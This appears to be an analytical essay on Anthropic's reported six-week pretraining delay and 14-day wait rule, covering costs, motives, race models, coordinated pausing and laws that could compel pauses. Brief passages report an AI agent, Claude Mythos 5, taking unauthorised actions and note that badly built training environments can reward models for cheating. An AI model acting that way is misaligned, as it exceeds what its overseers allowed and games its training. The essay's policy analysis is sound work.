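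The case matters because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so it is hard to tell how much its ambiguous test results contributed. Anthropic also had no obvious obligation to wait. In February it had withdrawn its general promise to pause, and neither of the two narrow promises it still had clearly applied. If Amodei's account is right, the remaining explanations are proportionate judgement and self-interest.

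### The delay and the 14-day rule

The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

Amodei gave two main purposes: better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend and value. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Anthropic is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code. This stops thieves from getting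 into the company by tampering with a supplier's product.

The alignment work includes cleaning the pretraining data and the RL environments, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating at a task, and the model may then cheat elsewhere.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, with no end date. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

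The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is a small step against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build ever more capable successors without human involvement. Amodei concedes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, but argues that it still gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. In February, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for only 24 hours before letting staff use it. The new wait is longer but covers only research on capabilities.

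Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not change the availability of current models, so customers keep the access they have. Amodei wrote in a footnote that Anthropic had not paused smaller-scale work, which would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. For instance, researchers can test new methods on small models and use the ones that work when the large run starts.

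*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN story, says that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models. But Amodei's paragraph on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, mentions only pretraining. The Associated Press, TechCrunch and Fortune also describe a delay to training, although Fortune's headline refers to a release. CNN's wording is probably imprecise, since a model that starts training late will usually come out late. If Anthropic is also holding back finished models, it is giving up more than it would by only delaying pretraining for six weeks.

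Anthropic had withheld at least one model from release earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reported in August that staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to sell it. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up sales of the model but kept using it for its own work.

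### What evidence the decision rested on

Amodei's stated reason for the delay was that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". In the paragraph giving this reason, he mentioned no capability threshold that the next model might cross and no test result suggesting that it would. The model didn't exist yet, so nobody could have tested it.

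Anthropic therefore based its decision on a forecast of what the model might be able to do and an assessment of the safeguards that would have to contain it. The assessment may have been quite firm, because Anthropic had found 18,000 security issues and so knew that its security had gaps, although we don't know from that number how many of the issues were serious.

The forecast was much less certain, but Anthropic had some reason to be cautious. METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems between one model and the next. Axios took Anthropic's August risk report as a sign that the company was struggling to understand the abilities and risks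 of its own models.

None of this shows that the next model will be dangerous. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had tested the model they applied to. In November 2026 it had less direct evidence and chose a response that cost more, which counts against the weak form of the suspicion. But this is a single case, and the possible loss had probably grown with the models' abilities, which could justify the larger sacrifice.

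Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay, but Anthropic had already paused training once that year. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and giving pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

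That earlier pause looks much like OpenAI's, since both were costly responses that came soon after an incident. The November delay had no such immediate trigger, but the July incidents could still have contributed to it by showing managers what their controls had missed. Raising standards four months after a failure is what a conscientious company should do, but it means the November decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if nothing had gone wrong.

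### What the delay costs

Anthropic is still selling its existing models, so the delay postpones only the extra revenue from the new model. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was about $17 billion, according to Fortune. If the new model added 20% to that, or $3.4 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would postpone about $1.6 billion.

The 20% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column of this table also relies on a second guess, that Anthropic's continuing research recovers two of the six weeks.

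| Assumed increase in revenue | Extra revenue per quarter | Postponed by six weeks | Postponed by four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 20% | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.6 billion |

These figures may be too low, because Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly and will probably be larger by the time the model goes on sale. But they count revenue, and the profit would be smaller because a popular model takes a lot of computing power to run. Postponed revenue also isn't necessarily lost. Anthropic would lose it for good if customers went to a rival in the meantime, or if the model's successor still came out on its original date, leaving this model less time on the market.

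If the 20% assumption is right, the delay would cost a little over 2% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Reassigning staff adds little direct cost. If 100 of them cost $2 million a year each (an invented figure), six weeks of their pay is about $23 million, which Anthropic would have paid anyway. The larger loss is the work they would have done on the next model.

Amodei put more weight on competition. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its closest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

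The AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller loss. In its model, the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small partly because research continues during the delay.

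Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic could launch one model more than a month late, and lose sales because of it, while its research fell only a few days behind. The forecast also leaves out the main benefit Amodei claims for the delay, that the model will be safer and harder to steal when Anthropic trains it. But if Lifland's figure is roughly right, Anthropic is giving up much less than six weeks of its lead in research.

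The 14-day rule could become a greater burden than the pretraining delay because it would apply to each new frontier model, not just once. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress driven by AI research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so it can drop it before the delays add up. Some critics think even Amodei's proposal for longer waits is too weak. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of news coverage, quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI calling the proposed waiting periods "too fast".

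### Doubts about motive and timing

The most damaging possibility is that there was no real delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is hard to rule out because the November date was internal. It could have reflected a firm booking of computing power or just an optimistic plan, and large projects often slip for ordinary reasons.

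Anthropic moved more than 100 people, some of them senior, which suggests more than a routine gap between runs. A false claim would also be risky because many employees would know the real schedule, and another commenter expected one of them to blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic now has public shareholders too, so misleading statements about its plans could bring legal trouble. The delay is probably real, though it may be somewhat shorter than six weeks if measured from when the run would actually have started.

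Besides running smaller experiments, Anthropic could use the computing power during the delay to do more RL on models it has already pretrained, or to serve more customers. It was short of capacity in June. If it still is, serving more customers with its existing models could recover part of the delay's estimated $1.6 billion cost, though the next model would still be late.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut on 19 November. On the day of the announcement its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, compared with an offering price of $83. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, so the rise was worth well over $100 billion to shareholders. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. But the announcement may not have caused the whole rise. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption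 had spread over the weekend, and the shares were up only about 7% when the market opened.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic called for an industry slowdown within days of filing to go public. The suspicion that such calls help to sell shares fits June better than November. By 30 November the company had already raised $81 billion, and a higher share price brought it no more money for the shares it had sold. The offering may instead have made the delay easier to afford, since $1.6 billion is about 2% of the proceeds. Amodei said only that the company had decided "recently", which could mean before or after the debut.

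Another commenter noticed that the delay ends around the time a new US Congress takes its seats. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also notes that calls for restrictions on AI are growing as power shifts in Washington. Amodei was fairly open about the political purpose, describing Anthropic's voluntary measures as a way to show that it believes in the principles he wants written into law. If the delay is meant partly to impress lawmakers, it still takes time away from training, but Anthropic has a motive for it unrelated to how dangerous the next model might be.

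Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation on safety. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, Nolan reports, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its debut. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, so losing the trust of people who care about safety could make hiring harder.

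OpenAI's slowdown probably did more than any of this to make the delay easier for Anthropic. OpenAI's pauses between July and October may have set its later models back by up to six and a half weeks, and Deutscher reports that the company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Anthropic could therefore wait six weeks without necessarily falling behind. The two companies' delays don't simply cancel out, though, because Anthropic had also lost several weeks in the summer.

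The commenter RogerDearnaley defends this kind of conditional restraint. A company that thinks it will build AI more safely than its rivals should go "neither too fast, nor slower than everyone else". If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, but slowing down alongside a rival can make it more likely. This describes Anthropic's position well. It also means that the company delayed when it had less to lose by delaying, as a self-interested company would.

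Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act for reasons that are not obvious. Nobody outside the company has shown that anything forced the November delay. If Amodei's dates are accurate, Anthropic postponed training on uncertain evidence, with no recent incident to explain the decision. That contradicts the most literal form of the suspicion that developers adopt safeguards only when they are cheap. The delay is not a clear exception, though, because OpenAI had also slowed down and almost all the evidence that the delay was a real sacrifice comes from Anthropic.

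### What outsiders could check

Amodei accepts that his word isn't enough. He wants the law to require AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and wrote that without them "it is difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say". Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could look for a plan dated before the decision that shows when pretraining was due to start and how much computing power Anthropic had reserved for it. They could then check records of what Anthropic's clusters ran between November and January to see whether it delayed the run and what it ran instead.

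It would also help to know what must improve before the run can start. In the summer, Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. For the November delay, Amodei has said the company must be satisfied with its progress, which leaves Anthropic to judge. If Anthropic published its criteria before January, outsiders could check whether it had met them when it resumed. Extending the delay would be strong evidence that the criteria matter, since Anthropic would be giving up more time after telling investors when to expect the run.

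The hard part of verifying the 14-day rule is deciding which uses of a model count as improving its successors. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in the code for the next training run, and Anthropic could call that either routine maintenance or capabilities research. Otherwise the rule looks simpler to verify, because an evaluator needs only the date when training ended and the date when staff first used the model to improve its successors.

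## How rivals and governments change the cost of stopping

Competition raises the cost of a pause (C in the expected-cost rule) and lowers the share of the loss that the pause prevents (r), because someone else may build the same system anyway. If rivals also stopped, C would fall and r would rise, so a joint pause might be worthwhile even if no company could justify pausing alone.

### A model of the race

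Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a well-known version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

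A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it considers a rival's success as good as its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures the second team's hostility to the leader. Overtaking is therefore better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses no more safety than that. With a lead of 0.3 over a fully hostile rival (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, it could choose 0.6.

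Teams choose different safety levels when they know less. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = μ/(ne). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these average chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
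|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, adding teams or enmity makes the race more dangerous. The paper also concludes that knowledge adds danger, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, but the table only partly supports this. In the table, teams take more risks when they learn their own position, but learning everyone's position does no further harm and sometimes helps, because a leader that sees a wide gap behind it can be careful and still win. Full knowledge is the most dangerous case when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 0% if teams know no positions, about 1% if each knows only its own, and about 10% if each knows everyone's.

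### How well the model fits 2026

In the model, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. This is close to Amodei's description of the industry, in which the leading American companies are only a few months apart. The idea of a single decisive prize has also become more plausible, because a small lead could become permanent if the gains from AI improving itself compound. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

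Other assumptions in the model fit real companies badly. It has one race and one disaster, whereas companies sell one product after another and learn from failures that fall short of disaster. OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack although its rivals had not agreed to wait. Safety measures don't always slow companies down either, since Anthropic's classifiers now need about 1% more computing. The model also leaves out ambiguous evidence, because its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. The teams can't inspect one another, make agreements or ask a government to enforce them.

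The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does. He thinks the danger is already great enough for a laboratory to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz disagreed in August, but with much less confidence than two weeks earlier.

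Mowshowitz argues the converse about Anthropic, that its racing leads others to race. The timing of events in 2026 gives both arguments some support, because Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down within months of each other. But both had also had security incidents that summer, so each may have been reacting more to its own failures than to its rival's restraint.

### Attempts to slow down together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told of the result and stop related work too, and they all resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Under this scheme, no developer gains by continuing, but the pause starts only after a clear failure, so an ambiguous result could leave all of them training.

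By August 2026 AI workers were asking only for the ability to slow down later. In a letter on "pacing the frontier", they called on the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Endorsing that request required almost no sacrifice from the companies, so it is poor evidence of what they would give up.

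On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026)). That weekend he publicly backed pacing and said it would have a cost, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports. The offer depended on others accepting it. The timing was also convenient for OpenAI, which had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power can train less and use some of the freed capacity to serve paying customers.

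In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which would make the precaution cheaper.

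The evaluators also address a gap in the race model, whose teams learn about one another's capabilities but never their safeguards. A company that agrees to wait needs to know that its rivals are waiting too, and without inspection it would have to trust them.

### The rules proposed on 30 November

By November Amodei wanted legislation. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the most far-reaching proposal, which would let the government block internal training runs as well as releases. In September Amodei had suggested controlling the pace by either limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or stopping models that become dangerously capable without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combined effect close to a licence to train.

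Anthropic also took some steps that did not depend on its rivals. Constantin reports that, besides delaying pretraining, the company is withholding new frontier models from the general public until its misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches have been delayed. This supports CNN's account and suggests that Anthropic gave up more than just six weeks of pretraining.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The industry would raise the limits as its confidence in safety methods grew, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before their models crossed each new level of capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control by building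 it. But Parekh notes that they did not specify an enforcer or a waiting period.

OpenAI's candidate for measuring the levels is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, Pachocki accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. A shared limit would be little use if each company could dispute where its model stood.

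The same report quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. That is a good reason for binding rules, but their plan has no way to stop a less cautious company from ignoring the standards. Amodei's plan has one, though an agency would still need a rule for inconclusive tests for dangerous abilities. Inconclusive results could stop a training run if the company had to prove that its model was safe, but training would usually continue if the agency had to prove danger.

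### China, antitrust law and the leaders' motives

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, so a long joint pause by American companies could use up much of their lead. The loss would probably be smaller than it appears, because some Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and would have less to copy during a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports for this reason. His argument is convincing for a pause of weeks, but much less so for one of several years.

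Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals who agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. In Mowshowitz's August post, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests an arrangement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. An industry body could then share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays.

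A company that says it would slow down if others did may be sincere even if it signs no agreement, because antitrust law may prevent it from signing one. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model or from publishing the conditions under which it would do so again.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies support limits to preserve their lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Amodei's June proposals to bring accusations that strict rules would lock in Anthropic's dominance. How much limits favor the leader depends on the rule. If every company stops on the same day, the leader keeps its lead. A capability threshold stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Once the leader has built the required safeguards, though, the threshold mainly hinders newcomers, which must pay for similar safeguards out of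 much smaller revenues. OpenAI's support for shared limits is some evidence against the charge, since it trailed Anthropic in revenue, but both companies are large enough to benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

### When the government asks or orders

In 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government directed it to suspend access to the model. Anthropic lost revenue, and its customers lost the use of the model. If Fable 5 brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the time (an invented share), each week of suspension would have cost the company about $90 million.

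This is little evidence about Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, because the company had already judged the model safe enough to sell. It does show that a government can impose a cost that a developer has declined to accept. Just before the directive, Amodei had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a legal power to block releases, limited to four kinds of risk and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he also asked for a defined administrative process, which would make it easier to see what evidence the government had relied on.

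OpenAI's delay to Astra was different, since a White House official said the company had volunteered its plans. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demanding that they pause AI development. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Sanders cites the attack on Hugging Face and the use of AI to create new viruses. He also quotes the companies' promises to stop, including Anthropic's 2023 promise, which it had withdrawn in February. Sanders had no power to order a pause, and Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was not interested in an extended one.

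The White House preferred cooperation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering making the framework binding. Audits could reveal that a company was ignoring ambiguous evidence, but they would not reduce what it would lose by waiting.

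### What present law can compel

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but neither state has given its officials a general power to stop a model on the grounds that tests leave its danger uncertain. Amodei describes both, which Anthropic supported, as transparency laws. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban when it amended the law.

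SB 53 has one stronger provision, which requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. California could therefore enforce a written promise to pause on ambiguous evidence. But the developer chooses what to promise, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A six-week delay might postpone $1.6 billion of Anthropic's revenue, so the fine alone would not persuade a company to wait.

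The European Union can go further. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. The European Commission can require them to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", which is less than proof of danger. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

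That is enough to compel a costly response on some ambiguous evidence, though perhaps not when the only problem is that a test can't rule out danger. The power to remove a model from sale also doesn't clearly include the power to halt training in California. A voluntary code of practice under the Act comes closer, because developers that sign it agree to decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, before they continue developing a model. But they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, much as they do in their own safety policies.

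Hammond observed in August that no US law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and releasing the result. Amodei has proposed a power over training runs to fill that gap. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a federal law would need President Trump's signature.

### If nobody else were racing

A lone team in the race model would choose perfect safety, because the only drawback of safety in that model is the risk of losing. A real developer without rivals would still have reasons to continue. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on competition. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also cited "tremendous" benefits in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023, and OpenAI still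 thinks it imperative to build smarter AI.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delay postpones benefits worth $1.5 billion and that a dangerous model would cause a loss of $500 billion. If rivals pressed ahead, the delay would prevent 20% of that loss, and a developer that counted the whole loss would wait if the probability of danger were above 1.5%. Without rivals, the delay might prevent 60% of the loss, and the developer would wait at any probability above 0.5%, though it would still go ahead at 0.3%.

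A developer that had no rivals but counted only a tenth of the loss would continue until the probability reached 5%, longer than the conscientious developer with rivals. Without competition, any given decision-maker would therefore stop sooner, but one that ignored most of the loss would still ignore it.
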